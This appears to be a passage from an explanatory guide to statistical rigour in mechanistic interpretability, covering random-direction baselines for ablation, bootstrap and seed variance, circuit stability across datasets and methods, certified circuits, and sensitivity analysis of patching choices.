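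There is a similar doubt about Luo and colleagues' sycophancy direction. In the pairs used to build it, the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes", so the researchers also tested the steering on questions where the user was right. Steering increased correction of mistaken users in all four combinations of model and scoring method, which is the result a paper would normally report. In three of the four, it also reduced support for users who were right. This pattern fits a general tendency to contradict the user better than an improved grasp of the facts, and a comparison with random directions could not have revealed it.

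### Random baselines for removing a direction

Researchers also test directions by ablation. If w is a direction of length 1, removing it means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

h_ablated = h − (h · w) w

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, applied this to directions found by probes in small four-layer networks. In the Parity task, the network tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and in the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang tested a transformer and a Mamba network, which carries a running summary of the input instead of using attention.

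The first control compared each probe direction with 500 random ones, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/501 (about 0.002). A second control tested whether removing any high-variance direction would do similar damage, using 200 random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's. Two tasks, two networks and two controls made eight tests. All eight results remained significant after Holm's correction, with p-values of at most 0.02, which is what the correction gives when the probe direction has a larger effect than every random one in every test.

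The size of the damage is less certain than its rank. The paper's appendix reports drops of 19% and 32% on Parity for the two networks, but its main text reports single-direction drops of at most 4.9% on that task.

Even a drop that no random direction can match doesn't show that the network needs the information the probe read, because the ablation may not have removed that information. Jiang trained new probes on the ablated activations, and in 58 of 60 combinations of task, architecture and training run, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's. On Dyck, the transformer's original and new probes both scored 100%.

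Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the rest of the network uses the first copy, its accuracy collapses, but if it uses the second, its accuracy doesn't change, even though it depends on y. A large drop therefore shows that the network relies on that particular direction, but the absence of a drop doesn't show that the network ignores the information.

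A test of necessity has to remove every copy of the information that a probe can find. Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, which removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until the probe does no better than chance or the procedure reaches a limit. The control removes the same number of random directions. The table gives the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that each ablation removed, averaged over four training runs. The activations have 128 dimensions. Mamba-2 is a later version of Mamba.

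| Task and network | Directions removed | Loss from probe directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 on average | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 on average | 46% | 0% |
| Dyck, transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |

On Parity, this largely reverses the impression left by the small single-direction drops in the main text. The last two rows show why the random control is essential. Removing any 100 of the 128 dimensions does great damage, so the 93% is weaker evidence about the probe's directions than the 83%.

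Jiang found one exception to the pattern. In one training run of Mamba on Parity, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe almost to chance, yet the network solved the task as well as before. The network may have stored the answer in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The control for these larger ablations matches the number of directions but not how much the activations vary along them, so part of the gap could come from removing more of the activation. In the larger pretrained models, the procedure reduced the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before reaching its limit, and Jiang treats the losses in those models as lower bounds on the loss that complete removal would cause.

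## How much does an effect change with the data and the analysis?

An effect that clearly exceeds its baseline in one experiment may shrink or disappear when somebody repeats it, as happened in one of Jiang's training runs. Results can vary for four reasons, and each needs a different check.

| Source of variation | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A head matters on some prompts and not on others | Standard deviation of the effect across prompts |
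| Sampled dataset | Another researcher would draw different prompts | Standard error or bootstrap |
| Random seeds | A second training run ends with different weights | Repeat the experiment with new seeds |
| Analyst's choices | Zero ablation instead of mean ablation | Repeat the analysis under other defensible choices |

Adding prompts reduces only the uncertainty that comes from sampling the dataset. An experiment with 10,000 prompts can therefore give a precise answer that holds for only one training run or one metric.

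Which seeds to vary depends on the claim. Researchers explaining GPT-2 small need only its published weights, but they should still repeat any random step in their method, such as training a probe or drawing noise. Researchers claiming that transformers in general solve a task in a certain way need several trained models, and their sample size is the number of models, not prompts.

### The standard error and the bootstrap

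Suppose that ablating a head lowers a score by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts (invented figures). The standard error estimates how much this average would typically vary from one set of n prompts to another:

standard error = (standard deviation across prompts) / √n

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean.

| Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval for the mean effect |
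|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 / √20 = 0.067 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| 500 | 0.3 / √500 = 0.013 | 0.17 to 0.23 |

With 20 prompts, the true average effect could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to more than 1.5 times the estimate. With 500 prompts, the margin of error is only about 0.03. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful when a few templates generate all of them. If each template supplies m prompts, and the effects on two prompts from the same template have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

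n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 500 prompts from 10 templates and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 500 / 10.8, or about 46. The standard error is then 0.044, more than three times the figure in the table.

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by repeated sampling. From 500 prompts, the researcher draws 500 at random, returning each one before the next draw, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The researcher recomputes the result on this sample and repeats the process, often a thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

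For a simple mean, the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as the formula. It is more useful for results without a simple formula, such as a normalised percentage or an entire circuit. If the prompts come from templates, the researcher should redraw whole templates. Even then, the bootstrap can't show how the result would change for kinds of prompt that the dataset lacks.

### What an average can hide

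An interval of 0.17 to 0.23 describes the average effect, but the effect may not be that size on any individual prompt. Suppose the head has an effect of 0.65 on 31% of prompts and no effect on the others. Its mean is still 0.2 and its standard deviation 0.3, so it has the same interval as a head with moderate effects on most prompts. A histogram would show the difference, as would this head's median of zero, but adding more prompts would only narrow the interval.

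An average can also hide a component's effect completely. If a head raises the score by 0.5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, its mean effect is zero.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found evidence that circuits differ sharply between types of prompt. They studied subject-verb agreement, in which "The books on the table" needs a plural verb and "The book on the table" a singular one. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates, then measured the overlap between circuits. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. A circuit based on scores averaged over both groups would combine edges that the model seldom uses together.

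Wu and colleagues saw similar dependence on templates in Pythia-160M and in the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. In one example, they patched a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, but this made the model favour singular verbs.

Low overlap alone doesn't establish separate mechanisms, as Bayat Makou and colleagues showed with copying circuits. It would be useful to apply their test here too and check whether the edges specific to one group of templates also improve performance on the other.

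Wu and colleagues tested whether training models to be sparse, with most of their weights at zero, forces different templates to share a circuit. The overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but so did the overlap between circuits for entirely different tasks, which reached a level comparable with the overlap between templates on one of the two tasks. The comparison across tasks is a useful baseline because a sparse model has fewer parts available for any circuit, which alone could explain the increased overlap between templates.

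Some variation between prompts comes from normalisation rather than from a difference in mechanism. Wu and colleagues scored each circuit by how far its normalised score was from 1. On one prompt, this error was 0.267 for a 31-edge circuit but about 80 for a larger one, though they had found both circuits for that prompt alone. The worst errors tended to occur where the full model's score barely changed between the clean and corrupted inputs, which makes the denominator of the normalised score tiny. The raw gap between the circuit and the model tended to be larger on the other prompts, where the model responded strongly. A histogram of raw differences therefore shows variation across inputs better than a histogram of percentages.

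### From noisy edges to unstable circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced variation through each stage of circuit discovery. They began with exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, measuring every edge on every prompt for the Mary and John and greater-than tasks. They summarised each edge by its coefficient of variation:

CV = (standard deviation across prompts) / |mean across prompts|

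The coefficient of variation was often close to 0.5, which means a standard deviation of about 0.1 for an edge with a mean effect of 0.2. These measurements involve no approximation, so the variation comes from the prompts and their counterfactual inputs.

Exact patching is too slow for most studies, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, as in edge attribution patching (EAP). The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) often exceeded 1 for EAP's scores. These scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by a larger factor, so their relative variation was greater.

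Circuit discovery averages the scores over a dataset, which reduces the effect of variation between prompts. With a CV of 1 and 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the mean would be only a tenth of the mean. Even a small error can matter, though, when the algorithm keeps the edges with the highest averages and discards the rest. Suppose two edges have true mean effects of 0.21 and 0.20, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the weaker edge will rank higher about 24% of the time. If the cut-off lies between them, the circuit will include only one of the two, even though their true effects differ by only 0.01. Averaging also does not correct an approximation that is consistently wrong about an edge.

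Méloux and colleagues reran the whole discovery procedure, using EAP-IG, on 100 bootstrap datasets to see how much the final circuits changed. The Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting circuits averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

The average covers very different cases. The table gives the mean Jaccard index for each combination, with the circuit error in brackets. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

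| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.34 (0.69) |
| Greater-than | not listed | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.33 (0.21) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.69 (0.75) |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks because almost every circuit for that combination has only one edge in the paper's comparison of methods. Without that combination, the average falls to 0.50. Several Llama circuits disagree with the model on most prompts, which makes them poor explanations regardless of their stability. Some of the instability may therefore come from searches that never found a working circuit.

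Circuits were more stable when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799) than when they bootstrapped the data. The paraphrasing average leaves out subject-verb agreement, but the contrast is even larger over the five combinations that appear in all three tests, which average 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than the choice of edges is to sampling noise.

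This interpretation may be wrong. On the Mary and John task, the circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B fell from 0.66 with bootstrap datasets to 0.15 with new ones, so the datasets probably differed in other ways besides how the researchers drew them. The result also seems to conflict with the near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found between groups of templates. Both findings could be true if each paraphrased dataset contained a similar mixture of templates, because averaging over the same mixture would give similar circuits.

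### Changing the method

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and ran seven versions of the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, then compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The table gives four of the results for the greater-than task. The number of shared edges can be calculated from the Jaccard index and the circuit sizes.

| Estimate of edge effects | Combined across prompts by | Replacement value | Edges | Shared with median circuit | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
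|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on inputs (the median circuit) | Sum | Mean | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | Sum | Counterfactual input | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | Median | Counterfactual input | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.20 |
| EAP | Sum | Counterfactual input | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.20 |

The drop to 0.086 reflects two changes and a large difference in circuit size. A 10-edge circuit can't have an index above 0.36 with the 28-edge median circuit, even if it lies wholly inside it. Changing only the replacement value gave a 16-edge circuit whose edges are all in the median circuit, so those two searches differed in where they stopped rather than in which edges they ranked as most important. Switching from the sum to the median lowered the index more. The 10-edge circuit shares only three edges with the 28-edge one, so it can share at most three with the 16-edge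 one.

This makes sense if many edges matter on only some prompts. An edge that matters on 31% of prompts can have a large summed effect and a median effect of zero. Summing selects for edges with a large average effect, while taking the median selects for edges that matter on a typical prompt. Either choice is defensible, but they will probably produce different circuits.

Three shared edges is also far more than chance would produce. If two sets of 10 and 28 edges came at random from GPT-2 small's 32,491, they would share 0.009 edges on average, and the Llama model has more edges to choose from. (Uniformly drawn edges are a weak baseline here too.)

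The circuit error stayed near 0.20 in six of the seven versions, even though the circuits were quite different. Five of the circuits, with 10 to 23 edges, also had the same divergence from the full model to two significant figures. On the Mary and John task, circuits with 3 to 12 edges had the same error, 0.69. The circuits may be so small that the output hardly depends on which edges they contain. Testing this requires the error of the fully ablated model, which the researchers' tables don't include. If that error is also about 0.20, the constant circuit error is no evidence that any of the circuits explains the behaviour.

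In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied the counterfactual input by adding random noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings at nine amplitudes between 0.01 and 5. The overlap between circuits changed with the amplitude, and its relative spread was greatest at about 0.2. Perhaps noise of this size disrupts the answer in only some draws, while weaker noise seldom does and stronger noise nearly always does. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of amplitudes, because a circuit that appears at only one may be specific to that level of noise.

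### How stable should a circuit be?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a circuit should have a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets before researchers call it stable. They describe this as a tentative guideline that needs wider discussion. Only one of the eight combinations in the bootstrap table meets it, and its circuits apparently had a single edge.

The threshold is strict for small circuits. Two 20-edge circuits must share at least 18 edges to exceed 0.8. Two 3-edge circuits must be identical, because sharing two edges gives a score of only 0.5. The threshold also needs to be used with a measure of faithfulness, since a search that always returns the same useless edge would score 1.

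The Jaccard index counts all edges equally. If two versions of a circuit share ten essential edges, and each has ten marginal edges that the other lacks, their index is 10/30, or 0.33. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that weighting edges by importance might reveal a stable core.

Their results suggest that a common core of edges exists for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. They varied all their choices at once to produce 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. The most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, and each of the 50 most common appeared in at least 49%. The ten most common include direct connections to the output from three of the last four MLPs, all of which belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found by hand. This agreement is encouraging, but late MLPs may matter for almost any prediction, so a comparison with unrelated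 tasks would help show how much of the core is specific to greater-than.

The study's main limitation is that all its circuits came from EAP and its variants. Méloux and colleagues argue that other methods face the same difficulty, because they also average over a finite dataset and then make a yes-or-no decision about each component. This is plausible, but other methods could be more or less unstable. The study's exact measurements cover only one small model, and all three tasks follow simple linguistic or numerical rules.

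They also distinguish an unstable estimate from a circuit that the data cannot identify. Better estimates or more data could reduce instability caused by noise, but no amount of data can single out one circuit if several satisfy the criteria equally well. The bootstrap results are compatible with either explanation.

### A better way to rank edges

One remedy is to estimate the edge effects more accurately. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, a modification of EAP-IG that costs about the same to run. Both methods move the input from its corrupted version to its clean version in small steps. At each step, they compute a gradient, which is the rate at which the output score would change with the edge's activation. They combine the gradients differently:

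EAP-IG score = (total change in activation) × (average gradient)

CEAP score = Σ (change in activation during the step) × (gradient at that step)

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, even if the activation hardly changed during that step. This can reverse a ranking, as an invented two-step example shows.

| Edge | Activation changes | Gradients | True contribution | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
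| A | 1, then 0 | 4, then 0 | 4 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| B | 0.5, then 0.5 | 3, then 3 | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |

Edge A contributes more, but EAP-IG ranks it below B because it includes a gradient of zero from a step in which A's activation didn't change. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's score always ranks the branches by the size of their true contributions, while EAP-IG's score does not always do so. This case is relevant to transformers because the residual stream is a sum, but later layers combine its parts in more complicated ways.

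The theorem covers ranking but not sampling, so it doesn't guarantee that CEAP's circuits will be more stable. Wu and colleagues tested this on three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with separate searches for each template. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, searched for a circuit in each set and compared the six pairs of circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with comparable faithfulness. CEAP can't remove the differences between templates, which the researchers attribute to the model.

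### Guarantees against changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, take a different approach, which keeps only the components that a search selects consistently. It works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often the search selects each component.
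3. Include a component if the evidence shows that its selection rate is above a threshold τ, and exclude it if its rejection rate is above τ.
4. Abstain on all other components, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

The method comes with a guarantee against editing the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The maximum number of edits is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

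For the greater-than task, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.90 and p = 0.99, which gives r = 50. If someone replaces 50 prompts, the chance that a run deletes all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, and the replacements can't affect such a run. At worst, the edge disappears from the circuit in the other 39.5% of runs. An edge selected in more than 90% of runs would then still be selected in more than 50.5%, so most runs would still include it.

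The procedure therefore guarantees only that the majority decision won't flip. Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that each certified decision stays the same for every dataset within r edits, but the proof in their appendix covers only the majority decision. An edit to the dataset could lower an edge's selection rate from 91% to 52%, and the procedure would then abstain and leave the edge out. The guarantee doesn't cover components on which the procedure originally abstained, and it holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the selection rates are estimates.

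Tolerating 50 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts requires a very demanding definition of stability. With p = 0.99, each run keeps one prompt on average, so an edge is certified only if the search finds it from almost any single prompt. (About 37% of the runs would keep no prompts, and the paper doesn't explain how the search handles them.) An edge that matters on only 31% of prompts would almost certainly be missing, however important it was on those prompts. The method is therefore better suited to finding a core that operates on every input than to finding everything the model uses.

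In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were smaller than EAP-IG's and just as accurate on new prompts. For the greater-than task, a certified circuit with 1% of the edges chose the right answer every time, whereas EAP-IG needed 4%. For the Mary and John task, the figures were 13% and 30%. When Anani and colleagues added distracting text to a harder version of the Mary and John task, the certified circuit was 91% accurate and the EAP-IG circuit was 85% accurate. They tried nine combinations of τ and p for each task and reported the best, which gives the certified circuits some advantage.

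The results for certified circuits in image classifiers need a different baseline. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, certified circuits were 95% accurate, uncertified circuits 83%, and the full network 78%. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A circuit for the crocodile class that labelled every image a crocodile would score 100%, so a score above the full network's isn't evidence that the circuit reproduces what the network does.

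Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds on 100 image classes, and the average Jaccard index between runs was 0.973. The seeds controlled which examples the procedure deleted, while the network and original dataset stayed the same. The result shows that 1,000 deletions are enough for a repeatable answer, but not that a retrained network would contain the same circuit.

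### Choices that change which components look important

A circuit can be stable under resampling and still depend on how the researcher measures effects. Zhang and Nanda tested this by varying the corruption method and the metric. One method replaces key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", and the other adds strong random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda measured recovery by the probability of the right answer, the logit difference or the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

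On the Mary and John task, they corrupted the second "John" and flagged heads using their cut-off of 2 standard deviations. With probability as the metric, each corruption method flagged six heads from the five main groups in the known circuit, but the two sets differed. Replacing the name identified one of the three name movers, three of the four heads that control where the name movers attend, and one of the two negative heads. Adding noise identified no name movers, two of the four controlling heads and both negative heads.

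With noise, a head that detects repeated names also appeared harmful, although earlier evidence indicates that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the task. On ordinary prompts, the name movers give "Mary" an average of 58% of their attention. When another name replaced the second "John", they still focused on one name, but it was "John" instead of "Mary". When noise replaced the second "John", they gave one name 26% of their attention and the other 21%. Restoring the heads that control the name movers brought their attention nearly back to normal after a name replacement but not after noise.

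The choice of metric can also hide components. With replacement, the probability metric missed one of the two negative heads. The corrupted model gives "Mary" a probability of only 0.03, and since a probability can't go below zero, no patch can lower it by more than that. The threshold for flagging a negative head was a drop of 0.027, so a head had to remove almost all the remaining probability to be flagged. The missed head lowered it by 0.022. The logit difference has no lower bound, and it identified both heads.

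The choice of corrupted word also mattered. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every combination of method and metric identified all three name movers. These results are compatible because different counterfactuals trace different information. A table of important heads is therefore incomplete unless it states which counterfactual was used.

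They also re-examined a well-known claim by Meng and colleagues that GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city that contains the Eiffel Tower, using MLPs in the early-middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a much weaker one with replacement. Across groups of different sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

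Restoring several layers together contributed to the peak. With noise and the probability metric, the effect of restoring three, five or ten layers at once was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of their separate effects. The layers may jointly do something that none can do alone, or the patch may block corrupted information from passing through them. In either case, the peak is an effect of the whole group rather than of the layer at its centre.

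Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement where possible, because it gives the model ordinary inputs. They prefer the logit difference to probability and suggest patching single layers before trying groups. These are good reasons to choose a main analysis, but readers still need to know whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

### When careful studies disagree

A dispute about small networks trained on group composition shows how much such choices can affect an explanation. Each network receives two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five cards, and must output the single element equivalent to applying one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. Wu and colleagues (2025; a different Wu from the one behind CEAP) reconciled them. According to Lan and colleagues,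 both explanations were partly correct, but differences in experimental method had prevented a direct comparison.

More data would not have settled the question, because each group could have narrowed its error bars without changing the assumptions behind its analysis. In such a case, it helps to apply both analyses to the same networks. Lan and colleagues use the dispute to argue for public, continuing review of interpretability experiments. For activation patching, they recommend testing several prompt distributions and tracking how the results vary.

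### How to run a sensitivity analysis

A researcher can look for such disagreements before publishing:

1. State the claim so that a result could contradict it, for example, "The last token of the subject has a larger effect than the middle tokens."
2. List the choices that could affect it, such as the counterfactual input, the corruption method, the metric, the ablation and the way of combining prompts.
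3. Before seeing the results, decide which options are defensible for this claim and give a reason for each exclusion. Probability is a poor choice for a claim about negative heads, for instance, because of its floor at zero.
4. Run every combination on the same prompts, with the same baseline and a bootstrap interval for each result.
5. Report the whole range and every reversal, along with the choices that cause it.

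Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of patching MLPs across all layers, then divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens. A ratio above 1 supports the claim in step 1.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The ratio ranges from 0.77 to 4.33, and the conclusion reverses when noise is combined with the logit difference. A paper that reported only the 4.33 ratio would make the last token look dominant. Under the combination Zhang and Nanda recommend, the last token's advantage is 22%. Without an interval for that ratio, we can't tell whether it is reliably above 1.

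Changing one choice at a time can miss a reversal. With word replacement and probability as the starting point, changing only the metric gives 1.22 and changing only the corruption method gives 1.74, both of which still support the claim. The reversal appears only when the metric and the corruption method change together. But three ablations, two metrics, two corruption methods and two sets of prompts already make 24 combinations. If each run takes a lot of compute, researchers can test a random selection of combinations and report how many they left out.

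The proportion of combinations that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. Three of the four ratios above exceed 1, but this doesn't make the claim 75% likely, because the analyses share the same data and the researcher chose which ones to include. Adding several similar metrics would change the proportion without adding much evidence. The range is also limited, because it covers only the choices that someone thought to test.

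A reversal doesn't always refute the claim either. The researcher may find a good reason to reject the analysis that produced it, such as evidence that noise disrupts the attention heads. But a reason found after seeing the results deserves less weight than one given in advance, so the paper should still report the reversal. If both analyses are still defensible, the researcher has to narrow the claim. In the example, the researcher could say that the last token has the larger effect when similar words replace the subject, and that which token has the larger effect under noise depends on the metric.
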